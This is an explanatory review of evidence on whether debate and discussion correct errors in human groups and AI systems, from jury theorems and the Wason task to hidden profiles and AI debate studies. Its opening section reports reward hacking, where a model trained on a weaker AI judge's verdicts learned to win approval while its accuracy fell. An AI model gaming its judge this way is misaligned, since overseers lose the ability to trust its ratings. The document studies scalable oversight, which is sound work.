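# Dialogue as error correction: the evidence on whether debate and deliberation improve factual and moral judgement

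## What does it mean for dialogue to correct an error?

People learn of many of their mistakes from others. A colleague spots a slip in a calculation, or a juror remembers testimony that the rest of the jury forgot. Courts, parliaments and scientific review all rest partly on the hope that such exchanges improve judgements. Philosophers and social scientists have long asked how often they do, and AI researchers now ask this too.

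AI developers have a practical reason to want a judge's errors corrected. They train AI systems partly on judgements: a person or another AI system rates an answer, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the judge errs in some regular way, the system can learn to exploit the error instead of doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model on mathematics questions, rewarded it according to a weaker model's verdicts, and kept the true answers aside for measurement. As training went on, the verdicts grew more favourable while the share of right answers fell. When the researchers added a critic that attacked each solution before the judge ruled, the judge stayed accurate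 for much longer, and the trained model's best score was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. That gain is small, but it is more useful that accuracy held up, because on most tasks nobody has an answer key that would show when to stop training.

The problem gets harder as AI systems begin to do work that their supervisors cannot check without help. Methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge more capable systems are called scalable oversight, and some of the best-known are forms of dialogue.

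Evidence on correction comes from five settings. In human group discussion, people answer a question, talk it over and answer again. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of the public, gives them balanced information and moderated discussion, and surveys them again. In conversation between a person and an AI, a chatbot responds to one of the person's beliefs. In judged debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, human or AI, who decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In peer discussion, which papers often call multi-agent debate, several AI models answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own.

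### Right, wrong and who decides

A correction is a change from a wrong judgement to a right one, and a corruption is a change from a right judgement to a wrong one. Both definitions require a ground truth, an answer established independently of the dialogue, against which a researcher can score the judgements. If the answer were not independent, a group could make itself right by agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets the same condition for any theory of how well groups decide: whatever makes a decision correct must not depend on who took part, how they deliberated or how they counted the votes.

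The condition is easy to meet for arithmetic but not for moral questions, though people do try to correct one another's morals. Moral feedback consists of the objections, reasons and reactions that others give to someone's moral judgement or conduct. The philosophers Jefferson and Sifferd consider it vital to moral agency because people think about what those around them would accept when deciding, for example, whether to eat the last piece of cake or leave extra earnings off a tax return. But those around them can have bad values, and someone who gives way to them may move from a right judgement to a wrong one. The question of what standard could make a moral judgement count as mistaken is separate and harder.

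### Counting corrections and corruptions

Suppose that a share *a* of a group starts out right. Dialogue corrects a share *c* of the members who start wrong and corrupts a share *h* of those who start right. The group gains (1 − *a*)*c* and loses *ah*, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*

If dialogue leads 30% of the members who are wrong to switch to the right answer (*c* = 0.3) and 10% of those who are right to switch to a wrong one (*h* = 0.1), a group of 100 with 60 right at the start gains 12 right answers and loses 6, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. At the same rates, a group of 100 with 90 right at the start gains 3 and loses 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. Gains and losses balance when initial accuracy *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *h*), which is 75% here. Dialogue raises accuracy in groups that start below that level and lowers it in groups that start above, even though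 wrong members are three times as likely to switch as right ones in both.

So a discussion can favour the truth, in the sense that wrong answers are less stable than right ones, and still make an accurate group less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges, three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04% accuracy after discussion, while the model alone scored 87.81%. When the copies initially agreed on the right verdict, they kept it. The loss in accuracy came from cases where they initially disagreed. In 35–40% of those cases, the copy with the right verdict gave it up.

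Comparing accuracy before and after a discussion shows only the net change, which can hide both corrections and new errors. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of the model GLM-4.6 discuss 200 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 152 questions before the discussion. Afterwards, it was wrong on 6 of those and right on 5 of the other 48, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%.

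The same bookkeeping can show why one format does better than another. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The participants judged each claim before and after either a debate between two AI advisers or a consultancy with one. Among participants with mainstream views about the disease, debate raised accuracy and consultancy lowered it. From the published shares of judges who switched in each direction one can work out *c* and *h*:

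| Case | Right at start | *c* | *h* | Break-even | Right at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 panel (Li and colleagues) | 76.0% | 10% | 4% | 73% | 75.5% |
| Mainstream judges, debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 64.2% | 43% | 13% | 76% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream judges, consultancy (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.4% | 42% | 36% | 54% | 55.9% |

A lone adviser and a pair of opposed advisers corrected nearly the same share of judges who started out wrong. Nearly all of the difference between the two formats came from judges who started out right. The lone adviser talked more than a third of them out of their correct answer, while the opposed pair did so with about an eighth. Counting only the wrong judges who were corrected would have made the formats look equally good.

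Still, trying only to prevent corruption would be a mistake. Li and colleagues calculated what would have happened if all 6,525 discussions had been skipped and the first majority answer kept. This would have prevented 251 corruptions, but also 804 corrections.

If *c* and *h* stay constant from round to round, every group drifts towards its break-even point, whichever side it starts from. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* for models that revise their own answers. Accuracy after a round is the right answers kept plus the wrong ones repaired, or *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, and each round closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the break-even point. In the worked example that fraction is 40%, so the weaker group goes from 60% to 66% and then 69.6%, the stronger one goes from 90% to 84% and then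 80.4%, and both approach 75%. Yang and colleagues found that curves calculated from one round of revision closely matched the accuracy they measured over five. However, their models worked alone. Constant rates look doubtful in a conversation, because arguments run out and the errors that survive a first round are probably harder to correct. For the same reason, *c* and *h* depend on the group and the questions, and a researcher cannot apply them to another group as if they were properties of the format.

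### Why voting is hard to beat

Even a clear rise in accuracy after dialogue may have other causes. People sometimes find their own mistakes when they look at a question again, and several answers pooled are often better than one. The fair comparison is therefore with a no-dialogue baseline, which is what the same participants achieve with the same time or computation but without hearing one another, for example by voting or reflecting alone. Consultancy is not such a baseline, because it is itself a conversation between the judge and one adviser. If debate beats consultancy, we learn that adding a second adviser helps, but not whether the judge needed an adviser at all.

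Voting is a demanding baseline for a reason that the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their chances are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy climbs towards certainty as the group grows. Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. Five such judges reach 68.3% and nine reach 73.3%, and none of them has said a word to another. (The theorem also cuts the other way: three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.)

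In the worked example, discussion raised individual accuracy from 60% to 66%. If it leaves three people in complete agreement, the group is right 66% of the time, about one point better than a silent vote of three and worse than a silent vote of five. If their remaining errors were somehow still independent, a vote after the discussion would be right 73.2% of the time. Most of the value of talking before voting therefore depends on how similar it makes people's mistakes.

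In tests on AI models, how much dialogue appears to help depends on the baseline. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran peer discussions with 23 small models. Three copies of a model answered each question over three rounds, reading one another's answers between rounds, for nine answers in all. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, a single answer was right 69.9% of the time and the discussion reached 76.5%. In the transcripts, wrong answers were changed to right ones more often than the reverse. But a majority vote over nine answers given without discussion scored 76.8%, so the discussion did no better than voting alone. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. In its model, agents who are alike and all hear one another are on average no more likely to be right after a round of discussion than before, so most of the improvement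 comes from the vote.

Condorcet's result requires judges to be independent, meaning that knowing whether one is right doesn't help predict whether another is. If three judges are each right 60% of the time but always err together, their majority is also right 60% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because voters who never influence one another may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same faulty method. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem in its place, under which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. If the shared evidence misleads everyone on a fifth of all questions, adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. Copies of a single AI model have a great deal in common even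 before they talk to each other, so their errors may not be independent.

Dialogue reduces whatever independence people's judgements had, since people who have heard the same arguments have more causes of error in common, but it also gives each of them more to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy conjectures that deliberation usually makes individuals more competent, while granting that groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. When most people start out wrong, a majority vote on their first answers will confirm the error, whereas in dialogue an argument from the minority might undo it. In the discussions that Ferreira and colleagues ran, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. A study that compares discussion with a vote weighs these corrections against the correct majorities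 that discussion turns wrong.

### Changed minds, agreement and confidence

Many studies of persuasion and deliberation have no ground truth and measure something easier, such as how many people changed their minds. But the amount of change is a poor guide to whether errors were corrected. In discussions recorded by Li and colleagues, panels of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, yet the Llama panels lost 8.5% of their correct majorities and the Claude panels 2.2%. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared the verdicts of a single model with those of a three-member panel on whether some evidence supported a claim. Where the two differed, the panel was right in 54.3% of cases on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. The panel ran on a different model from the single judge, so these results can't be attributed to discussion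 alone, but they do show that a changed verdict is, by itself, little evidence that an error was corrected.

Agreement does not show that an error has been corrected either. A group may converge because a good reason has reached everyone, or through conformity, when members adopt an answer because others hold it, whatever their reasons. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, instructing some to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. The panels read a debate and then had to reach a consensus. Their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% as they did. Copies in the minority gave up their answer 53.8% of the time and copies in the majority 5.1%, so whether a copy switched depended more on how many others disagreed with it than on the merits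 of its answer.

The evidence on whether confidence indicates accuracy is mixed. In Ji's panels, models' confidence after the discussion had a correlation of only 0.10 with being right, but 0.69 with the same model's confidence beforehand; the models had mostly kept the certainty they started with. Human judges' confidence was a better guide. Among the people Carro and colleagues tested, 61.3% were right after reading a debate, compared with 74.0% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Confidence can therefore indicate accuracy, but how well it does so depends on the judge and on the kind of conversation that produced it. Among the mainstream judges Rahman and colleagues studied, those who began wrong and stayed wrong gained more confidence from a single adviser than from a debate.

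## Do people reason better when they argue together?

People who reason alone often fail simple logic problems, and when they review an answer, they tend to look for reasons to keep it. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that this pattern, which psychologists have mostly regarded as a defect, makes sense for an ability that evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Their argumentative theory of reasoning predicts that a person who reasons badly alone will reason much better in a disagreement. If that is right, a single group member with a good argument should often be able to correct a mistaken majority.

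Mercier and Sperber define reasoning as consciously considering the reasons for a conclusion, unlike intuition, which supplies a conclusion without them. Their account starts with communication, in which listeners learn a great deal from other people but risk being misled. Listeners therefore judge how far to trust a speaker and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still convince them by showing that the conclusion follows from premises they accept.

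A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against her own view and can offer the first passable argument that comes to mind, since she can try another if it fails. A listener who wants to avoid being misled has to be more demanding. We would therefore expect people to produce one-sided arguments for their own opinions and assess other people's arguments more strictly. In one line of experiments that Mercier and Sperber review, fewer than one participant in ten managed to test their own hypothesis by trying to refute it, even when told to. More participants tried to when the hypothesis came from someone else.

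On this view, looking for arguments on only one side does harm mainly when nobody challenges them. When people disagree but all want the truth, each can look for arguments for one side and let the others test them, which takes less effort than having everyone examine every option.

### Objections to the theory

People don't always assess arguments fairly. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime, with nearly identical methods and opposite results. Participants rated the study that contradicted their view as much worse conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion, so they produced counterarguments instead of the evaluation the researchers had asked for. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people in real discussions usually have opinions too. The theory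 needs an independent way to predict when a listener will evaluate an argument and when she will only rebut it.

Several critics pointed out that groups can reason very badly. Members may suppress their doubts to preserve unity, or talk one another into more extreme versions of their existing views (group polarisation). Mercier and Sperber answer that the theory predicts better reasoning only when people genuinely disagree. If everyone starts on the same side, each member adds arguments for it and nobody challenges them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* similarly says that discussion seems to help when members have common incentives but disagree. This is a narrower claim than "groups reason better", and committees often fail to meet the condition.

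Other critics accepted that reasoning might have evolved for argument but thought people had since adapted it to private thinking. Mercier and Sperber allow for this and maintain only that argument is its main function. The dispute matters little for error correction, because people could be lenient with their own arguments and strict with others' even if reasoning did not evolve for argument. A more practical concern was that most of the evidence came from Western students. Mercier and three colleagues later found that Japanese participants also did significantly better on a standard logic problem when they worked in groups.

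### The Wason selection task

The most striking evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The right answer is E and 7:

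- **E** is a vowel, so an odd number on the back would break the rule.
- **K** is not a vowel, and the rule makes no claim about consonants.
- **4** cannot break the rule. A vowel on the back would fit it, and a consonant would be irrelevant.
- **7** is odd, so a vowel on the back would break the rule.

People seem to pick the cards that the rule mentions and then find a justification. When researchers change the rule so that it forbids an even number behind a vowel instead of requiring one, people still pick E and 4, which is now correct. They do much better when they want the rule to be false. In one version, the rule was that every member of a group had a certain trait. More than half of participants solved the task when the trait was unflattering and they belonged to the group, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition.

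People working alone solve the standard task about 10–20% of the time. When Moshman and Geil had students discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70–80% got it right. Later replications found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in a study by Maciejovsky and Budescu and from 20% to 63% in one by Mercier and colleagues. In Mercier, Trouche and colleagues' *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, most participants, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion helps.

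Majority voting could not produce such figures. If five people each have an independent 20% chance of being right, a majority will be right only 6% of the time, but at least one will be right 67% of the time. The group results therefore suggest that one correct member is usually enough for the group to reach the right answer. In Moshman and Geil's study, some groups probably found the answer even though none of their members had started with it.

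### Arguments or confidence?

Groups may instead succeed because the member with the right answer is also the most confident, and the others follow her because she sounds certain. If so, the group would be right through conformity, and a confident member with a wrong answer would be just as persuasive. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, set out to separate the effect of confidence from that of arguments.

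In the first experiment, students in Paris solved short problems without group discussion. Each problem had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the student must find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first. Each student then read a printed argument from another participant, without tone of voice or words like "obviously" and "I guess" to show how confident that person was. Students switched answers in 18 of 40 cases when they had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of 35 when they had been right and read an argument for the wrong one. The correction rate *c* was therefore 45% and the corruption rate *h* was zero, and dialogue with those rates can only raise accuracy.

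The next experiment measured confidence. Online participants read that Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick, and that Paul is married and Patrick is not. They had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most answered that this cannot be determined, because they weren't told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. After reading that argument, 39% of those who had been wrong switched, and nearly all of them explained the answer correctly. None of the 19 who had been right changed their answer. Among those who had been wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could be chance.

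Two further checks strengthen the result. When Trouche and colleagues altered the problem so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of 26 people accepted it. In pilot studies, only about 5% of people changed their answer while writing down a justification, so few would have corrected themselves unprompted.

Then came face-to-face discussion, where confident people have more chance to dominate. Swiss students tried the same problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups that included a correct member, the group adopted her answer, including five in which she stood alone against members who agreed with one another. In four of the 11, somebody with a wrong answer had been the most confident. (The researchers left out a twelfth group, which had a correct member but decided that widowers might count as neither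 married nor unmarried.)

However, only 31 of the 55 students whose groups reached the correct answer then solved two new problems of the same kind on their own. The other 24 may have accepted the answer without fully understanding the argument, or the new problems may have been harder. Either way, a group's members have learned less than its final answer suggests.

Ten-year-olds behaved much like the adults on two arithmetic problems, where the right answer won in 14 of the 15 groups that had a correct member. On a third problem, the right answer won in only 8 of 13 groups, and confidence mattered more. In that problem, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He gains €20, but many children said €10, because buying the stamp back at a higher price looks like a loss that cancels the first profit. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the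 children who were right could do the sums but couldn't explain why €10 was wrong.

Earlier studies had found a larger role for confidence. In one, pairs worked on easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, but when the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, pointed out that few researchers had observed whether correct members demonstrate their solutions. Their own analysis found that unsure members who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves. Trouche and colleagues reply that some people in such studies had guessed correctly from a list of options and so had no argument to offer. This is a fair reply, but real committees also include people who guess correctly and experts who are shy about speaking.

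Seeing the right answer without the reasons for it does not seem to be enough. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it. When they could only show one another their answers, it spread little or not at all. But people can also learn without arguing. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much. The researchers credit the pooled information and the feedback bidders got from their payoffs, which discussion groups normally lack.

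### When one correct member is enough

The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin had already worked out which problems should behave like this. He distinguished intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgemental ones, which do not. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for demonstrability. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Members who cannot find the solution themselves must know enough to recognise it, and a member who has found it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to them.

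Where these conditions hold, one correct member is often enough to bring the group to the right answer, a pattern known as "truth wins". On many other problems with right answers, two correct members are needed. *Group Problem Solving*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oregon, calls this pattern "truth-supported wins" and describes it as the usual rule, except on puzzles solved by a flash of insight. On matters of judgement, the majority usually prevails.

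These rules make a great difference to what a group can correct. The table gives the chance that five people reach the right answer, assuming that their first answers are independent:

| Each person right alone | One correct member suffices | Two needed | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

In the last column, discussion achieves the same result as a silent vote. The gain from discussion is the difference between that column and the others, and it is largest where most people start out wrong.

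Demonstrability is also a matter of degree. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a rule. The groups recognised correct rules about as well as the second-best individual did, and rejected implausible ones as well as the best individual did. This fits the logic of such problems, since one counterexample can refute a rule but several matching examples cannot prove it.

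### Estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower

Many factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, have a correct answer that a group can't prove through discussion alone. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, put questions of this kind to 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Participants first answered eight questions alone, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

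The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five first estimates that people made alone. But the average of four groups' answers, representing 20 people, had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 people's first estimates.

Averaging explains part of this. The expected squared error of an average of *n* independent estimates is:

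bias² + variance / *n*

A larger crowd shrinks the second term, because high guesses offset low ones, but it doesn't reduce the first term, bias, which is the error people share. With 1,400 estimates, almost all the remaining error is bias, so four group answers could be more accurate only if discussion had reduced it. Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates, though the statistical evidence was modest (*p* = 0.03).

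Discussion also made the members of each group more alike and the groups more different from one another, which is why combining several groups helped. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first estimate in the hall, because people who had talked to different neighbours did not share the same mistakes. Talking in small groups and then averaging across them kept some of the independence that would have been lost in one large discussion.

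A second chance to think does not account for the improvement. On the four questions that nobody had discussed, averages of the revised estimates were less than 3% more accurate than averages of the first ones. What happened during the minute of talk is less clear. The groups' answers were more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the first estimates, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 100 students, the students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" as the best description of what they had done. Such reports are weak evidence, and the students may have counted one person remembering a relevant fact as sharing arguments.

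The evidence is also narrower than the size of the crowd suggests, because all the comparisons between group and individual answers use the same four questions, which the students in the follow-up answered too. The paper's tiny *p*-values for those comparisons come from 1,000 overlapping samples of the same 280 groups, so they give little idea of how the method would do on other questions. In a 2026 review of this literature, Carro and colleagues cite the result as evidence that very short discussions can help, but stress how much the wisdom of crowds varies with conditions. Members of the original study's team later tried a similar format with moral questions, which had no true value to measure error against.

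### How far the result extends

Whether an answer is demonstrable depends on the people as well as the problem, and argument can spread a mistake when the best reasons available support it. In a 1993 study that Trouche and colleagues discuss, 13-year-olds did worse after talking over a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed. They had not learned the concept, so the children with the wrong answer may have had the better arguments. Mercier and Sperber similarly argue that the geologists who rejected continental drift in the early twentieth century reasoned well enough from what was then known.

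Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which arguments were most likely to prevail, and they warn against extending the result to less clear-cut ones. For problems whose solution people can check once someone explains it, the experiments are strong evidence that discussion corrects many errors, changes few right answers to wrong ones and easily beats a majority vote. For estimates, good but narrow evidence supports averaging the answers of several small groups that have talked separately. When members cannot show one another who is right, these experiments give little reason to expect discussion to do better than a vote.

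## When does discussion entrench mistakes?

Discussion can leave a group worse off than voting without it. The best-known way this happens is group polarisation, in which discussion moves a group's average view further towards the side it already favoured. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, predicts that people who are moderately critical of a war will sharply oppose it after talking to one another. Whether that shift is a mistake depends on the war, but if the group starts on the wrong side, discussion takes it further from the truth.

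Group polarisation can happen in a single group, and its members often become more alike as they become more extreme. This differs from "polarisation" in politics, which usually means that two camps grow apart.

### The Colorado experiment

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. All of them discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, describes the participants as self-identified liberals and conservatives, so nearly everyone was talking to people on their own side.

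The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which significantly widened the gap between the cities. Opinions within the groups also became significantly less diverse. The opinions participants gave anonymously shifted in the same way, so people were not just pretending to agree with their neighbours.

Schkade and colleagues did not score the opinions against a ground truth, and for civil unions it is hard to say what one would be. But suppose that one of these questions has a right answer somewhere on the scale from most liberal to most conservative. If the two cities' averages move apart in opposite directions, at least one city must have moved away from that answer, wherever it lies.

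The sample of 63 people was small, and the researchers deliberately grouped like-minded people together. They expected similar results in real public deliberation unless organisers took precautions, because political views cluster by place. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review by Caluwaerts and colleagues, covers 80 studies of discussions ranging from short classroom sessions to citizens' assemblies lasting several weekends. Discussion generally reduced polarisation when organisers followed the principles of deliberative democracy, for instance by providing facilitators, and increased it more often when they did not. A test across 21 deliberative polls likewise found no regular tendency for groups to polarise. Organisers often take several precautions at once, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

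### Why like-minded groups shift

One explanation of group polarisation is that people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for that side, so in discussion each hears new reasons for what she already thinks and few against it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate this with three people choosing between options A and B. There are seven arguments for A and four for B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows the four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each person also knows one more argument for A that the others haven't heard. Before the discussion, each person knows five arguments for A and four for B. If they share everything, each knows seven for A and four for B, and prefers A more strongly.

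This group was right to polarise, because its members now know more and the evidence favours A. Polarisation becomes a mistake when the arguments made within the group are more one-sided than the full range of arguments. A group whose members all come from one side of a political divide is at risk of this.

The other main explanation is social comparison. People want to compare well with the rest of their group, so when they find that others hold the favoured view more strongly, they strengthen their own. The anonymous opinions in Colorado don't rule out this form of conformity, since people can come to believe a view they first adopted to fit in.

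Transcripts of real discussions can help compare the two explanations. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied 617 participants in an online deliberative poll held with 38 American colleges and similar institutions in 2021. The participants discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. A language model rated 6,232 of their statements on whether the speaker supported the proposal, whether she gave examples or anecdotes, and whether she added anything new. The researchers compared these ratings with the change in each group's average opinion, measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

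Expressed support was the strongest predictor of how opinions shifted. Opinion moved 1.6 points further in favour of a proposal after a wholly supportive discussion than after a neutral one, and 1.2 points further even among people who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger where speakers gave more examples, but novel arguments made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the argument-pool explanation, which holds that opinions shift mainly because people hear arguments that are new to them.

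The evidence is not decisive, though. The estimate for novelty is so imprecise that new arguments could strengthen the link nearly as much as examples appeared to. Participants already convinced by the briefing materials would also have voiced more support, so some of the opinion change may have happened before the discussion. Goyal and colleagues studied randomly assembled groups, and the balance between arguments and social pressure may differ in groups of like-minded people.

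### Hidden profiles

A group may also hold all the evidence it needs and fail to use it. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people who must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two facts that point to guilt, and each knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each member therefore sees more evidence for guilt, and a vote without discussion would go 3–0 for guilt. Together, however, they know three facts for innocence and only two for guilt. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, where the evidence as a whole favours one option but the part that each member holds favours another.

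If the three discuss only what they all know, they will hear two reasons to convict and none to acquit, and may well become more certain of the wrong verdict. This can easily happen even if no one conceals anything. Suppose each person has an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact known to all three then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of coming up, and a fact known to only one person has a 30% chance. All three facts that favour the suspect come up 2.7% of the time. If each person's chance of mentioning a fact is 70%, that rises only to 34%.

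Stasser and Titus expected a second bias on top of this one, since people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. They tested both ideas with students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones. B and C had four of each. (The remaining facts were neutral.)

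In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person. They also read all of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. Each of these groups could have pieced together the full profiles by talking, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In a third set of groups, the researchers divided the facts so that half the members would lean towards B and half towards C.

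| What members read | Members preferring A before | Groups choosing A | Members preferring A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Partial facts favouring B | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Partial facts dividing members between B and C | 21% | 12% | 17% |

Discussion helped the fully informed groups. It did not increase support for A in the partly informed groups, and in the second row the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% to 75%. After the discussion, members of the partly informed groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which everybody had already read. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, although other members could have told them several new ones.

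The third row matters for the argumentative theory of reasoning, which predicts that groups do well when their members genuinely disagree. Stasser and Titus had also expected disagreement to help, but it did not. A dispute between supporters of B and C gives neither side a reason to bring up A's merits. All seven partly informed groups that chose A included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

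In this experiment, "best" means only that the group's combined information favoured A. The study therefore measures how well groups use what they know. This only partly determines how often they are right, because a real group's combined information may be misleading.

Many experiments have since repeated the design. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to a summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of its members' unique information a group pooled, but only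 0.25 with the share of discussion spent on that information. Mentioning each unique fact seems to matter more than discussing it at length, though more capable groups may simply be better at both pooling information and making decisions.

Sharing every fact would not solve the whole problem. In a 2010 experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told some participants what the other members of their supposed group preferred. Of these participants, 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who were not told. The gap remained even when one of the supposed members preferred the right option. People also give more weight to facts that fit their own first choice. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that this bias alone would make almost half of groups fail even if they exchanged all their information.

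Members' reactions to one another can make this worse. In a later study by Mojzisch and colleagues, people thought more highly of a partner who mentioned facts supporting their own preference. When partners showed this approval, people went on to mention more such facts.

### Agreeing on the wrong number

People can converge on a mistaken estimate without exchanging any arguments. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, including some about crime statistics, and let them revise their answers several times. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers became more similar and their confidence rose, but their combined estimate became no more accurate.

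Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 40, 60 and 110, an average of 70. If each person then moves halfway towards that average, the guesses become 55, 65 and 90. The average is still 70, but the guesses now span 35 points instead of 70, and the true value lies outside their range. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start out biased, where estimates bunch around the wrong value and people see an agreement that may be far from the truth.

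The three individuals have improved, however. Their guesses are now off by 30 on average, down from 37. For any set of estimates:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average + variance

In the example, the right-hand side falls from 900 + 867 to 900 + 217. People who converge become more accurate individually, on this measure, as long as their average gets no worse. This may be why some experiments look more favourable to social influence. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, participants in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale, but this does not show that the group's average improved.

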